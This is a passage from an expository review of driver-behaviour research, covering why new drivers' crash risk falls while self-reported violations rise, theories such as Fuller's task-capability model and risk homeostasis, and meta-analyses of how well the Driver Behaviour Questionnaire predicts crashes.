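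That comparison is ambiguous because the second group had driven about twice as far, an average of 2,955 km against 1,487 km. Equal scores mean that errors per kilometre had roughly halved if people answered by thinking of how many errors they had made, but that nothing had changed if they thought of how often errors happen on a typical drive. The word "often" allows either reading, both in this questionnaire and in the DBQ.

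### Which crashes become rarer

Researchers can also look for improvement in drivers' descriptions of their crashes. *Accident rates and behavioural characteristics of novice drivers in the TRL Cohort* (West, 1998) used an earlier British study of people who passed their driving tests in 1988 and 1989. Each year for three years, the drivers wrote short accounts of any crashes they had been in. West sorted 3,221 crashes by what physically happened, so that the classification did not depend on drivers admitting fault.

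With annual mileage held constant, drivers became less likely to lose control of the car, to run into the vehicle in front and to hit something while reversing. Loss of control made up 11.9% of crashes in the first year and 7.3% in the third. There was no significant change in how often they were hit from behind, or in crashes where one driver pulled out across another's path.

The improvement looks like an effect of experience. Among those who passed at 17, 18 or 19, crashes fell with time since the test, while age made no significant difference. But West also found that, for the same second-year mileage, people who drove more in their first year did not have fewer crashes in their second. The correlation was slightly positive (.03), though it should have been negative if practice protects drivers. People who drive a lot may differ from others in ways that hide the benefit of practice, or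 time since the test may matter for reasons other than distance driven.

These results partly support the idea that errors fall with experience, since losing control and reversing into a post are often failures of skill. But they suggest why the DBQ might not detect the improvement. Its errors scale mostly covers failures to see or judge other traffic, and the crashes most like those failures, where a driver pulls out in front of someone, showed no clear decline. West had fewer than 250 crashes in which the reporting driver did this, and he used a strict test (*p* < .001), so he could easily have missed a moderate fall.

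### Why crash risk falls while the scores do not

Crash risk falls greatly with experience. Kuipers and colleagues cite Dutch figures in which new drivers aged 18 to 24 are 4.5 times as likely to crash as experienced drivers aged 30 to 59. Risk drops substantially over the first two years, mostly in the first year. Roman and colleagues add that it falls steeply in the early months, whatever age people start driving.

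Crashes can fall with experience even though violations rise. In the research that Roman and colleagues cite, violations correlate only about .13 with reported crashes. If that relation also held for changes within a driver, the average rise of 0.42 standard deviations in ordinary violations would add about 0.05 standard deviations to crashes, and a small improvement in anything else could outweigh it. The relation may not hold within drivers at all, because people who violate more can crash more than others even if everyone becomes safer with practice. The main questions are therefore what improves and why the errors scale doesn't detect it.

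Timing may be part of the answer. The first Cohort II survey came six months after the test and combined those six months into one score, so it could not show whether errors were very common for a few weeks and then fell.

For *Why do drivers become safer over the first three months of driving?* (2018), Day, Thompson and colleagues interviewed 13 drivers aged 17 to 19 about one, two and three months after the test. In the first weeks, most had trouble with gears, steering or their position on the road. Many worried about stalling, and some waited at junctions for very large gaps in traffic in case they did. Within two months, all of them said they handled the car better and could do so without consciously thinking about it. With experience, they also felt better able to anticipate other drivers. All of them drove faster as the months went on.

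Thirteen interviews are too few to show how common these changes are, and none of the 13 drivers had crashed, so the study also couldn't link the changes to crashes. Still, better handling seems the most plausible single reason why crashes fall without a matching fall in error scores. It fits West's finding that loss-of-control crashes became rarer, and few DBQ items cover handling.

De Winter and colleagues suggest that drivers have trouble remembering their own errors. Drivers may also miss errors as they make them. A beginner who is busy with the clutch may fail to see a pedestrian and never know it. A year later, the same driver has attention to spare, makes fewer such errors and notices more of those that remain, so the number reported stays level or rises. This could explain the whole pattern, but it is hard to test with a questionnaire because drivers cannot report errors they didn't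 notice or don't remember.

They also suggest, drawing partly on Bjørnskau and Sagberg, that drivers judge themselves against people with the same amount of experience. If the whole group improves together, each driver still seems about average and keeps giving the same answers. This would keep scores level but would not make them rise.

Day and colleagues suggest that more reported errors might be a sign of growing skill, because practice lets people drive with little attention and slips are more likely in such tasks. If so, lapses, which are mostly harmless, should rise more than errors, many of which are misjudgements. But the estimated rises are almost the same, at 0.23 and 0.20 standard deviations. The drivers Day and colleagues interviewed also described handling the car automatically within two months, while Cohort II's scores were still rising at three years.

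**Hazard perception.** Roman and colleagues propose that drivers become better at spotting developing dangers, a skill that the DBQ may not measure. Other studies find that experienced drivers look around more widely on demanding stretches of road. The evidence is weaker for the early months, when crash risk falls fastest. Day and colleagues cite a small study that found no substantial difference in hazard perception one, five and nine months after the test. Hazard-perception scores also correlate with DBQ errors, as described earlier, so a large improvement in this skill should probably show up partly in the errors scale.

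Some of the Dutch learners took a course of about four hours in which they practised scanning for hazards and experienced simulated crashes. They passed the driving exam in fewer attempts than the other learners, but 10% of them reported a crash in their first year, compared with 9% of those without the training. This is weak evidence against the hazard-perception account, because the learners went through the crash scenarios only once and only 124 trained drivers answered the question about crashes.

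Drivers may also learn where each violation is dangerous. Suppose that speeding once adds 1 unit of risk on a clear, straight road and 20 on a wet bend. A beginner who speeds 40 times a month, 10 of them on wet bends, takes on 30 + 200 = 230 units. If the same driver later speeds 60 times a month but only 3 times on wet bends, the total falls to 57 + 60 = 117 units, about half the earlier risk despite 50% more violations.

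Some findings suggest that drivers may learn to violate more safely. Lajunen and colleagues cite an experiment in which experienced drivers slowed down more in fog than inexperienced ones. In West's data, the link between violations and running into the car in front was strongest in the first year. Drivers may have learned to choose safer times and places for violations, but greater skill could also have made the same violations less dangerous. Researchers would need to know where and when people speed to distinguish between these explanations, and most DBQ items measure only how often they do it.

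## Why rule-breaking can rise as skill grows

New drivers report more violations during the same years in which they get better at handling a car. Some explanations attribute the rule-breaking to growing skill. Others attribute it only to repeated trips or a change of companions, and would predict more violations even from a driver who never improved.

### Violations that go unpunished

Speeding usually saves a little time and rarely ends in a crash or a fine. People tend to repeat behaviour that is rewarded, so each time drivers speed without consequence, they become more likely to speed again. *Testing Models of Driver Behaviour* (Lewis-Evans, 2012) identifies this kind of learning in several theories of driving. It also summarizes a 2001 review by Huguenin and Rumar, who describe drivers as weighing what is likely to happen against what they stand to gain. Because crashes are unlikely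 and speeding is attractive, drivers often make the unsafe choice.

An invented example shows how misleading experience can be. Suppose a driver makes 500 trips a year and saves three minutes on each by speeding, or 25 hours in all. Each trip carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fine, which the driver dislikes as much as losing 10 hours, and an extra 1 in 20,000 chance of a crash, which is as bad as losing 1,000 hours. The expected cost over the year is

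500 × (10/1,000 + 1,000/20,000) = 5 + 25 = 30 hours,

so speeding is a bad bargain. But about 97.5% of such drivers will get through the year without a crash caused by speeding, and one who pays a single fine is still 15 hours ahead. About 96% finish the year with a net gain, so their own experience tells them that speeding pays.

Something like this happened to a few of the 13 young drivers whom Day and colleagues interviewed. Six of the 13 had a device in the car that reported their driving to their insurer. At first they kept to the speed limit because of it. Over time they found that it didn't register every time they went over the limit, and they tended to drive a little faster.

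If violations rose mainly because drivers break rules and go unpunished, people who drive more should learn faster, and their violations should rise more. The growth curves from Cohort II give this little support, since mileage was barely related to violations at any survey. Extra mileage might add nothing if a few dozen trips were enough to learn this, but then violations should have stopped rising well before the third year, and they did not. Reinforcement probably contributes to the rise without explaining most of it.

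### Spare capability

The psychologist Ray Fuller proposed an explanation that depends directly on skill. His task-capability model compares the driver's capability with the demand of the driving task. Capability is what the driver can do at that moment. It starts with basics such as reaction time, increases with training and experience, and is reduced by fatigue, drink or emotion. Demand depends on the road, the weather, the vehicle, other road users and the driver's own speed. Once demand exceeds capability, the driver loses control and crashes, unless saved by luck or by someone else getting out of the way.

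Fuller added that drivers try to keep the difficulty they feel within a preferred range, which he called task difficulty homeostasis. Suppose, in invented units, that a driver has a capability of 60 and likes to keep 20 in reserve, so she chooses a speed at which demand is 40. If practice raises her capability to 75, the same speed leaves 35 in reserve and the drive feels too easy. She can restore the old reserve by speeding up until demand reaches 55.

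In this model, a driver with spare capability could make driving harder without breaking a rule, for example by taking a more difficult route or talking to a passenger. Violations rise only if the rules keep driving easier than drivers prefer. This becomes more likely as they improve, because the speed limit doesn't rise with their skill.

Day and colleagues' interviews fit this account. Many of the drivers believed their lack of competence had limited their speed in the first weeks, and all attributed their later increase in speed to better skills and more confidence. They also followed other vehicles more closely and accepted smaller gaps at junctions. These are the drivers' own explanations, though, and people may not know why they speed up.

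A larger difficulty is that crash risk falls steeply with experience. If drivers used all their new capability to go faster, their reserve would never grow and they would lose control as often as before. So either they use only part of it, or beginners have less in reserve than they think. Simons-Morton (2019) supports the second possibility in *Keeping Young Drivers Safe During Early Licensure*, arguing that beginners misjudge both the road and their own skill, and sometimes make the task harder partly to find out what they can manage.

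### Do drivers aim for difficulty or avoid discomfort?

Fuller and two colleagues tested part of the theory in 2008 by showing people video clips of roads, with the speed increasing in 5 mph steps. Ratings of difficulty rose steadily with speed, as Fuller expected. Ratings of how risky the drive felt also rose steadily, which he did not expect, and the two ratings correlated at .81. Estimates of the chance of crashing stayed low until the speed passed a certain point.

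Lewis-Evans ran a similar experiment in a driving simulator, with nine speeds in random order on two roads. Ratings of difficulty and felt risk stayed low and roughly level up to about 50 km/h on a residential road and 110 km/h on a dual carriageway, then began to climb. When people could choose their own speed, they settled just below the point where the ratings started to rise. This looks more like going as fast as possible without feeling any difficulty than like seeking a preferred amount of it.

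In another of Lewis-Evans's experiments, people had to hold a set speed while doing a demanding mental task. Those who had to drive below their usual speed sped up, even though they rated the drive as harder and riskier. Fuller's theory predicts that they would slow down to compensate. Lewis-Evans thinks the mental task interfered with the effort of driving slowly, so they fell back on habit. If so, some speeding that the questionnaire counts as a violation is really an error.

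These results fit better with a theory that Näätänen and Summala published in 1974. In this theory, drivers normally feel no risk. They go faster for reasons such as being on time or enjoying the drive, until they cross a learned safety margin, such as a minimum time to react to the car in front. Crossing it feels unpleasant, so they slow down. Drivers with ability to spare will therefore speed up only if they have something to gain, whereas in Fuller's theory they would speed up because the task had become too easy.

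Näätänen and Summala's theory can explain a rise in violations if the warnings become rarer with practice. Lewis-Evans writes that "learning to drive is learning not to fear", and suggests that beginners may lose their fear faster than they learn to recognize hazards. He found the same threshold pattern in experienced and less experienced drivers who were following another car, so any such change must happen early. He did not test complete beginners, who might feel at risk almost all the time.

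### Wilde's risk homeostasis

Gerald Wilde made the much stronger claim that drivers keep their crash risk at a level they accept, which they choose by weighing the benefits and drawbacks of risky driving. In this theory, called risk homeostasis, drivers who perceive less risk than they accept drive less carefully until the risk returns to that level. If better skills halved the risk of driving at a given speed, for instance, drivers would speed up until the risk had doubled again. Training, better brakes and wider roads therefore could not reduce crashes for long unless they also changed the risk people were willing to accept.

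One objection is that drivers can't perceive crash risk accurately enough to regulate it. The chance of crashing on any one trip is tiny, and most safety measures change it only slightly. Lewis-Evans's results strengthen this objection, because people who feel no risk at their usual speed have no feeling of risk to keep constant.

The theory is also hard to test. Nobody can measure the target level of risk separately from the behaviour it is meant to explain, so if crashes fall, a defender of the theory can always say that people have come to accept less risk. In reviews from the 1980s, Michon called such explanations circular. Huguenin and Rumar thought the theory largely unfalsifiable, though they also said a considerable number of studies supported it.

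New drivers are hard to explain with Wilde's theory, because their crash risk falls as their skill improves. He could answer that beginners underestimate the risk, or that their target level of risk drops as they mature, but without independent evidence those answers are circular. The weaker claim that drivers offset only part of a safety gain by taking more risks is easier to defend. It is also enough here, because it allows violations to rise while crashes fall.

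### Confidence that outruns skill

Drivers decide how to drive based on how skilled they think they are. When Lewis-Evans asked people to rate the chance of a crash for themselves and for an imaginary driver identical to them, they rated the other driver as more likely to crash. If confidence grows faster than ability, drivers may take risks that their skill does not justify.

Skid training is a useful test because it tries to raise skill directly. In an experiment published in 1996, Gregersen randomly divided 53 Swedish learners into two groups and gave each a 30-minute session in a car set up to behave as if the road were slippery. One group practised emergency braking and swerving to become as skilled as possible. Instructors tried to show the other group that their skill in such an emergency was limited and unpredictable. A week later, the skill-trained group rated their own ability higher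 than the other group rated theirs, but they performed no better.

So half an hour of instruction can change confidence without changing measured skill. But without a third, untrained group, we can't tell whether the skill training raised confidence or the other training lowered it. The experiment also didn't measure whether the more confident learners went on to commit more violations.

Evaluations of longer courses provide more evidence about safety but less about the cause. According to Simons-Morton, a 2013 review by Beanland and colleagues found no evidence that courses in skid control and other advanced handling make drivers safer, and some suggestion that they increase risk. He also says a 2004 Finnish study of skid training by Katila and colleagues showed that people drove more recklessly afterwards, though their own summary is more cautious. A plausible explanation, which Simons-Morton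 presents as a presumption, is that drivers worried less about getting into a skid because they felt able to get out of one.

Some drivers may also claim more skill than they believe they have. *Optimism Bias*, a paper on drivers who rate themselves too highly, cites a 1997 study by McKenna and Myers in which people gave lower estimates of their skill when they expected someone to check those estimates. According to the paper, the evidence on reducing overconfidence is limited and conflicting, and the most promising results come from training like that of Gregersen's second group.

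### Attitudes and other people

Research on the theory of planned behaviour focuses on what people intend to do and mostly leaves out driving skill. The psychologist Icek Ajzen developed the theory in the 1980s. It explains an intention by three things: whether the person thinks the act is good or bad, whether people who matter to them would approve (the "subjective norm"), and how much control they think they have over it. Intention and perceived control then predict the behaviour.

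In *Intention to commit driving violations*, Parker, Manstead and colleagues (1992) applied the theory of planned behaviour in a survey of 881 drivers about drink-driving, speeding, following too closely and risky overtaking. For all four, drivers' intentions were more closely related to whether they expected other people to approve than to their own attitudes. In *Extending the theory of planned behaviour*, Parker, Manstead and Stradling (1995) studied cutting across traffic to leave a motorway, weaving between lanes and overtaking on the inside. They could predict intentions much better when they also asked drivers whether the act was morally wrong and whether they would regret it.

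The intentions drivers state in a survey may not match their behaviour on the road. *Applications of the theory of planned behaviour to drivers’ speeding behaviour* (Elliott, Armitage and Baughan, 2004) reviews earlier tests of this and reports two new ones. The earlier tests include a 1997 study by Parker, who recorded the speeds of 726 drivers at the roadside and later interviewed 318 of them at home.

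| Study | What the theory predicted | Variation explained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parker and colleagues, 881 drivers | Intention to exceed a 30 mph limit by 10 mph | 47% |
| Parker's 1997 study, 318 drivers | Speeding the drivers reported | 56–63% |
| Parker's 1997 study, 318 drivers | Speed recorded at the roadside | 10–11% |
| Elliott and colleagues, almost 600 drivers | Keeping to the limit, as reported three months later | 32 points more than background factors |
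| Elliott and colleagues, 74 drivers | Speeding in a simulator one week later | 24 points more than background factors |

Elliott and colleagues' studies included age, sex and mileage as background factors, and the larger study also included social class. These factors explained 17% of the variation in the survey and 19% in the simulator.

Parker's results drop sharply, from about 60% to about 10%. People like to give consistent answers, which makes intentions look closely tied to reported behaviour. But a roadside measurement captures only a moment of someone's driving, so it probably understates the true relation. The simulator recorded a whole 5 km drive and gave a better result, although 74 people are too few for a precise estimate.

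These studies mostly explain why one driver speeds more than another. To explain why speeding rises over time, they would need at least one factor in the theory to change as drivers gain experience. Attitudes might change, since Elliott and colleagues point out that past behaviour can influence them, and people who have often sped without harm may come to see speeding more favourably. Growing skill could also increase perceived control, but this could lead to either more speeding or less, because a better driver may find it easier to keep to the limit as well as to exceed it.

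Simons-Morton reports that crashes and near-crashes are rare while learners drive with an adult, then increase sharply when they get their licence and begin to drive alone. When a parent is in the car, newly licensed teenagers also brake and swerve abruptly about as rarely as experienced adults do. He concludes that they can drive more safely but choose not to. Parents may help by pointing out hazards, and families may choose easier trips, so choice is probably not the whole explanation. But a teenager's skill doesn't change much overnight, so the sudden jump in risk after the test suggests that something other than skill is involved.

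Pressure from other people explains the slower rise less well. In the first weeks, all the drivers in Day and colleagues' study felt pressure from cars behind them to go faster. By the end of the third month, all but one felt secure on the road and noticed less of this pressure, yet they were driving faster than before. Passengers had mixed effects. One driver said friends had been patient at first and now expected more speed, while other drivers learned to tell off difficult passengers or stopped giving them lifts.

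### What has to change for violations to rise

Fuller's account is the only one that requires drivers to actually become more skilled. Overconfidence requires only that they believe they have improved, and ordinary practice or half an hour on a skid pad could produce that belief. Reinforcement depends on trips where nothing goes wrong, and fear fades with familiarity. Social pressure can increase violations as soon as a driver is around different people, even the day after the driving test.

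To separate these causes, researchers would need to measure handling skill, confidence, mileage and passengers repeatedly in the same drivers. If violations rose after tested skill improved among drivers with the same mileage and confidence, that would support Fuller's explanation. The studies described here show that the causes are plausible, but not how much each one contributes to the rise.

The explanations also suggest conditions under which violations should *not* rise. One is that the driver promptly suffers for breaking the rule. The Norwegian researcher Truls Vaa gives the example of pedestrian crossings. A driver who fails to slow down at a flat crossing usually suffers nothing, because pedestrians are seldom there and pose little danger to a car. At a raised crossing, the driver risks damaging the car every time.

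Feedback without consequences may achieve little. In a trial that Simons-Morton describes, he and his colleagues put cameras and motion sensors in teenagers' cars and recorded several months of driving without feedback. They then switched on a light that blinked after an abrupt manoeuvre. The rate of such manoeuvres didn't change in the group that received only the light, but it fell significantly in the group whose parents could also watch video of each event and received a weekly report. Few families looked at the videos and reports every week, so the possibility of consequences may have been enough. As with the earlier counts of hard braking, though, the trial can't show whether deliberate rule-breaking fell.

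Enforcement also has to be reliable enough to change what drivers learn. In the invented example, a fine was as bad as losing 10 hours and speeding saved three minutes per trip, so fines alone would cancel the gain if police caught 1 speeding trip in 200 instead of 1 in 1,000. The driver would then receive two or three fines a year, often enough to notice. If detection has gaps, drivers may learn how much they can get away with, as the young drivers with insurance devices did after slowing down at first.

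Restricting when people may drive can reduce crashes without much enforcement. Many American states forbid newly licensed teenagers to drive late at night or with several teenage passengers. Simons-Morton cites a meta-analysis of 14 studies in which such licensing schemes reduced crashes by 16% among 16-year-olds and 11% among 17-year-olds. American police have put little emphasis on enforcing the rules, but most parents and teenagers approve of them and say they follow them. The schemes seem to work mainly by keeping beginners out of the most dangerous situations, so they could reduce crashes even if beginners were just as willing to speed.

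## How well errors and violations predict reported crashes

Researchers first claimed that errors don't predict crashes at all, and only later that violations predict them better than errors do. In *Driving errors, driving violations and accident involvement* (Parker, Reason and colleagues, 1995), responses from more than 1,600 drivers again fell into separate groups of lapses, errors and violations. Drivers who reported more violations were more liable to crash, but those who reported more errors or lapses were not.

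Stradling, Parker and colleagues, in *Normal behavior and traffic safety*, reviewed this and other work by the Manchester researchers. Drivers who reported more violations had more crashes over three years, both in the years before they filled in the questionnaire and in the years after. They had more active crashes, for which they were responsible, and more passive ones. The link with passive crashes could arise because a driver who cuts in or jumps a red light may get hit as well as hit others. But high-mileage drivers also reported more violations, and they have more chances to be hit.

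Larger datasets have led researchers to think that both errors and violations predict crashes. Until the late 1990s, according to de Winter and colleagues, researchers believed that only violations did.

### Combining the surveys

In 2010 de Winter and Dodou combined the available surveys in a meta-analysis, which covered more than 45,000 respondents according to de Winter's *Using driver behaviour to predict accidents*. The zero-order correlation with reported crashes was .13 for violations and .10 for errors, so errors also predicted crashes, though weakly.

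Those averages come from studies that reported their correlations in a table. De Winter and Dodou separately averaged results that appeared only in the text, appeared in tables limited to significant effects, or came from analyses that held other variables constant. In this second group, violations correlated with crashes barely more strongly than errors did (.07 versus .06).

The 2015 update by de Winter and colleagues added dozens of samples. It also dropped four studies that had counted crashes over varying periods, such as a driver's whole life. Older drivers have had longer to crash but report fewer violations, so lifetime counts can hide a real link. (One passage in the update prints the two 2010 correlations the wrong way round.)

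| | Violations | Errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Samples | 67 | 56 |
| Drivers | 57,480 | 66,028 |
| Average correlation with reported crashes | .13 | .09 |
| 95% interval | .12 to .15 | .07 to .10 |
| Variation between samples beyond chance (I²) | 63% | 49% |

The intervals come from a random-effects model, which allows the true correlation to differ between samples. The intervals don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain why violations correlated more strongly with reported crashes than errors did.

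Violations predict reported crashes only slightly better than errors do. Violations account for about 1.7% of the variation in reported crashes and errors for about 0.8%. In the samples where the figure was available, an average of 31% of drivers reported a crash. Starting from that rate, a straight-line prediction puts the chance of reporting a crash at 37% for a driver one standard deviation above average on violations, and at 35% for a driver equally far above average on errors.

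The last row of the table shows how much the correlations differ between samples. If all 67 violations samples had the same true correlation, *Q*, a measure of these differences, would be about 66, one less than the number of samples. It was 179.4, and the excess of 113.4 is 63% of that total, which is the I² value. Some of the variation therefore reflects real differences between samples, so the average of .13 may not fit a particular group of drivers.

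Age is one source of these differences. The correlation between violations and crashes tended to be weaker in samples with a higher average age (*r* = −.38 across 66 samples). The correlation between errors and crashes showed no such trend (*r* = −.03), so the advantage of violations over errors as a predictor is probably larger among young drivers and small or absent among old ones. Older drivers may break rules in less dangerous ways. A less likely explanation is that they have too few crashes to predict, because that should have weakened the correlation for errors too.

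Versions of the questionnaire with more items, factors or answer options predicted crashes about as well as those with fewer. De Winter and colleagues also found no clear sign that small studies with striking results had inflated the averages. However, *The Driver Behaviour Questionnaire as accident predictor*, a rival meta-analysis, attributes much of the correlation to selective reporting and survey bias, and estimates the true correlation for violations at below .07.

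### Why the correlations have to be small

Crashes depend partly on luck, which limits how well anything can predict them. De Winter and colleagues calculate this limit by supposing that we know each driver's *crash liability* exactly. This is the average number of crashes the driver would have if the same three years were repeated many times. Even then, we couldn't predict perfectly who would crash in the three years that actually happen.

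The ceiling on the correlation follows from the variance of crash counts, which is the square of their standard deviation:

1. Crash counts vary because drivers differ in liability, and because drivers with the same liability have different luck. The total variance is the sum of these two parts.
2. When crashes are rare and independent of one another, the variance from luck equals the average number of crashes per driver, *m*.
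3. The variance from liability depends on how much drivers differ. It can be written as *m*²/*k*, where *k* is larger when drivers are more alike.
4. Liability's share of the total variance is therefore (*m*²/*k*) ÷ (*m*²/*k* + *m*), which simplifies to *m*/(*m* + *k*).

Since this share is *r*², the highest possible correlation is its square root:

*r*max = √(*m*/(*m* + *k*)).

De Winter and colleagues set *k* at 1, which means most drivers have a low liability and a few have a very high one. Drivers typically report about 0.5 crashes each over three years, so the ceiling is √(0.5/1.5), or .58. A simulation of five million drivers gave the same value.

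Fewer crashes lower the ceiling, and so does a population of drivers who are more alike.

| Average crashes per driver | How liability is spread | Highest possible correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | Mostly low, with a few very high (*k* = 1) | .58 |
| 0.5 | Evenly from zero to twice the average (*k* = 3) | .38 |
| 0.5 | A narrow bell curve, standard deviation 0.1 (*k* = 25) | .14 |
| 0.16 | Mostly low, with a few very high (*k* = 1) | .37 |

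We can check the choice of *k* against Cohort II. In their first six months of driving, 12.1% of Rowe and colleagues' sample reported one crash on a public road, 1.1% reported two and 0.2% reported three or more. The mean is therefore about 0.149 crashes and the variance about 0.161. Luck accounts for 0.149 of the variance and differences in liability between drivers for the remaining 7% or so, which puts the ceiling on the correlation near .27, compared with .36 if *k* = 1. This estimate is rough because it depends on the few drivers who crashed more than once, but it suggests that new drivers are more alike in liability than de Winter and colleagues assume.

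There is a ceiling on how strongly any measure can correlate with crashes, so a correlation of .13 is not by itself a reason to dismiss the questionnaire. De Winter and colleagues give an example from 1957, when Stewart asked 346 Californian drivers for the fastest speed they had ever driven on a highway. Their answers correlated only .11 with their recorded crashes, and Stewart suggested re-examining whether speed enforcement was useful. But only 19% of the drivers had crashed, so even a perfect measure of their liability to crash would have produced a modest correlation.

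With a ceiling of .58, violations' correlation of .13 with crashes implies a correlation of about .22 with liability (.13 ÷ .58). For errors, the implied correlation is about .16. These correlations are higher, but even .22 leaves 95% of the variation in liability unexplained. De Winter and colleagues add that we shouldn't expect any single trait to capture liability, which also changes as people age, gain experience or go through a difficult period.

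The ceiling applies equally to errors and violations, so it can't explain why violations predict crashes better. It also doesn't show that the correlations are genuine, since drivers who are frank about everything could produce a correlation of .13 as easily under a ceiling of .58 as without one. And if the ceiling is low because most drivers have nearly the same risk, a score can come close to it without being much use. With the narrow bell curve in the table, for example, a correlation of .13 would be close to the highest possible.

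### Adding up three years of crashes

If the correlations are low because crashes are rare, counting crashes over a longer period should raise them. Samples in which drivers reported more crashes tended to have higher correlations, for both errors and violations. De Winter and colleagues tested the idea more directly with Cohort II, using the 975 drivers who had answered every relevant question in all four surveys. They extracted two factors, violations and errors, and compared the results from single surveys with those from all four combined.

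| | Average of the four surveys | Four surveys combined |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Violations and reported crashes | .14 | .24 |
| Errors and reported crashes | .11 | .19 |

The increase is close to what the formula predicts. Drivers averaged 0.18 crashes per survey and 0.72 in total, so with *k* = 1 the ceiling rises from about .39 to .65. Scaling the single-survey correlations by the same proportion gives .23 for violations and .18 for errors. Combining four questionnaires also makes the scores less noisy, which should raise the correlations a little more.

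After three years, 56% of these drivers had reported no crash. Those who had reported at least one scored 0.42 standard deviations higher on violations than those who hadn't, and 0.28 higher on errors. If scores follow a bell curve, the average driver who reported a crash scored higher on violations than about 66% of drivers who reported none, and higher on errors than about 61%.

Some of the correlation between errors and reported crashes is circular. One item asks how often drivers have reversed into something they had not seen, and anyone who has done so has had a crash. The item's correlation with reported crashes was .31 in the combined data, the highest of all 34 items. Reason and colleagues noticed the problem in 1991. Removing the item lowers the correlation for errors only from .19 to .18, so the item matters little here, but it could matter more in a short questionnaire.

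Violations predicted crashes better than errors by .05 in these data, but this difference is less certain than the one in the meta-analysis. Even if errors and violations predicted crashes equally well, a gap this large would appear in about one in ten samples of 975 drivers, according to a rough calculation that allows for the overlap between the two scores.

De Winter and colleagues repeated the analysis with De Craen's longitudinal survey of young beginners, in which 382 people had answered fully on five occasions. Combining the surveys raised the correlation for violations from .09 to .19, but raised the correlation for errors only from .03 to .04. The gap between violations and errors is much larger here. However, the sample is small, so each combined correlation could easily be off by .1.

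### Whether to put both scores in one equation

Violations and errors might predict crashes only because young people or high-mileage drivers score higher on them. De Winter and colleagues therefore ran regressions on the combined Cohort II data with age, sex and mileage held constant, entering each score alone and then both together. They also repeated the analysis with each value replaced by its position in the order (a rank transformation), so that a few drivers with extreme scores or many crashes couldn't dominate the result.

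| Scores in the equation | Weight for violations | Weight for errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One score at a time | .26 | .19 |
| One score at a time, ranked | .24 | .15 |
| Both scores | .20 | .08 |
| Both scores, ranked | .22 | .03 |

Age, sex and mileage explain little of the link between either score and reported crashes. Controlling for them, each score entered on its own has about the weight that its correlation would suggest. When both scores are in the same equation, the weight for errors falls by more than half, and after ranking it is no longer distinguishable from zero (95% interval −.04 to .11).

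This drop follows mostly from the overlap between the scores, which correlate .52 in Cohort II. With two predictors and no controls, the weight for errors is

(*r* for errors − *r* for violations × overlap) ÷ (1 − overlap²).

Here the weight for errors is (.19 − .24 × .52) ÷ (1 − .52²), or .09. Swapping the two correlations gives .19 for violations. So for the same drivers, violations lead errors by .05 in the correlations and by .10 in the weights. This may be why errors looked unrelated to crashes in some early research. A survey of 1,600 drivers would normally detect a correlation of .09, but it could easily miss a weight of .03.

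Including both scores is fair if the aim is to learn how much errors add once violations are known. By the same arithmetic, violations alone account for 5.8% of the variation in crashes in the combined data, and both scores together account for 6.3%. An insurer that already had drivers' violation scores would therefore gain very little by asking about errors.

A regression that includes both scores is a much less fair test of which kind of behaviour is more dangerous, because the result depends on why the scores overlap. If speeding makes drivers miss signs, and missing signs makes them crash, then holding errors constant leaves out part of the harm that speeding does, and the weight for violations is too low. If both scores reflect a general carelessness, the regression gives more weight to whichever score measures it more accurately. If the scores overlap because some drivers are more willing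 to admit things than others, including both helps a little, because each partly corrects the other for that willingness.

Violations probably predict crashes better than errors partly because the questionnaire measures violations more reliably. In the Spanish retest described earlier, reliability was .83 for ordinary violations and .58 for errors. Random noise shrinks a correlation in proportion to the square root of the reliability. If those figures held generally, removing the noise would raise the correlation with crashes from .13 to about .14 for violations (.13 ÷ √.83) and from .09 to about .12 for errors (.09 ÷ √.58), which would roughly halve the gap. The Spanish sample is too small and too particular to support an exact correction.

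De Winter and colleagues advise caution about such regressions, partly because errors and violations were slightly negatively correlated in their simulator studies. The zero-order correlations seem a better basis for comparing the two scores, as long as they aren't treated as estimates of causal effects.

Rowe and colleagues divided the overlap differently, using their general factor for all items and specific factors for each group of items. They used the 12-item version to predict public-road crashes in the first six months, holding age, sex and mileage constant. The table shows how the odds of reporting more crashes change when a score is one standard deviation higher.

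| Factor | Entered alone | Entered with the other factors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General | +23% | +21% |
| Ordinary violations | +28% | +15% |
| Aggressive violations | +21% | +4% (not significant) |
| Lapses | +8% | +1% (not significant) |
| Errors | −5% (not significant) | −9% |

Drivers who scored higher on the specific errors factor reported *fewer* crashes once the other factors were included. But this factor reflects only the small part of the error scores that isn't shared with the other items, so it doesn't measure how many errors a driver makes. Rowe and colleagues suggest that cautious people may commit more errors, or remember more of them, while otherwise driving safely.

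The table doesn't rule out errors predicting crashes in the ordinary way, since the general factor could capture most of what errors share with crashes. Similarly, aggressive violations lose nearly all their weight because they overlap heavily with ordinary violations. Rowe and colleagues point out that anger could still cause crashes by making people speed.

### Motorcyclists

The Motorcycle Rider Behaviour Questionnaire is a version of the DBQ for motorcyclists. In *The relationship between Motorcycle Rider Behaviour Questionnaire scores and crashes for riders*, Brown, de Rome and colleagues (2017) class speeding and stunts as intentional, and errors in traffic or in controlling the motorcycle as unintentional. This is close to the DBQ's division between violations and errors.

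*Errors and violations in relation to motorcyclists' crash risk* (Elliott, Baughan and Sexton, 2007) surveyed 8,666 riders using the 43-item questionnaire. Traffic errors were the main predictors of crashes when age, experience and annual mileage were held constant. Control errors and speed violations also predicted crashes for which riders accepted some of the blame.

The same three researchers and a colleague had reported a similar result in *The accident risk of motorcyclists* (Sexton, Baughan and colleagues, 2004). After mileage, the reported frequency of errors contributed more to crashes than any other behaviour. The researchers sent questionnaires to 30,000 British riders and analysed 11,360 replies. Of the riders whose replies they analysed, 11.7% had crashed in the previous 12 months of riding, counting minor spills. Both publications appear to draw on this survey, so they probably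 aren't independent evidence.

The 2004 report also gives reasons to doubt that rule-breaking is harmless on a motorcycle. Traffic errors were mostly failures to notice or anticipate hazards, but control errors mostly involved trouble handling the motorcycle at high speed, or choosing the wrong speed. A rider who enters a bend too fast and runs wide has made an error, but may have chosen that speed for fun. Sexton and colleagues write that the errors may be closely linked to careless, inattentive and fast riding, which they call "violational" styles.

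Their statistical model accounted for this by placing the causes in order, with attitudes and riding style affecting behaviour, and behaviour affecting crashes. Riding style, enjoyment of motorcycling and a liking for speed all predicted errors, which in turn predicted crashes. Errors will often be the strongest predictor in such a model because they come last before the crash, even when a liking for speed led to them.

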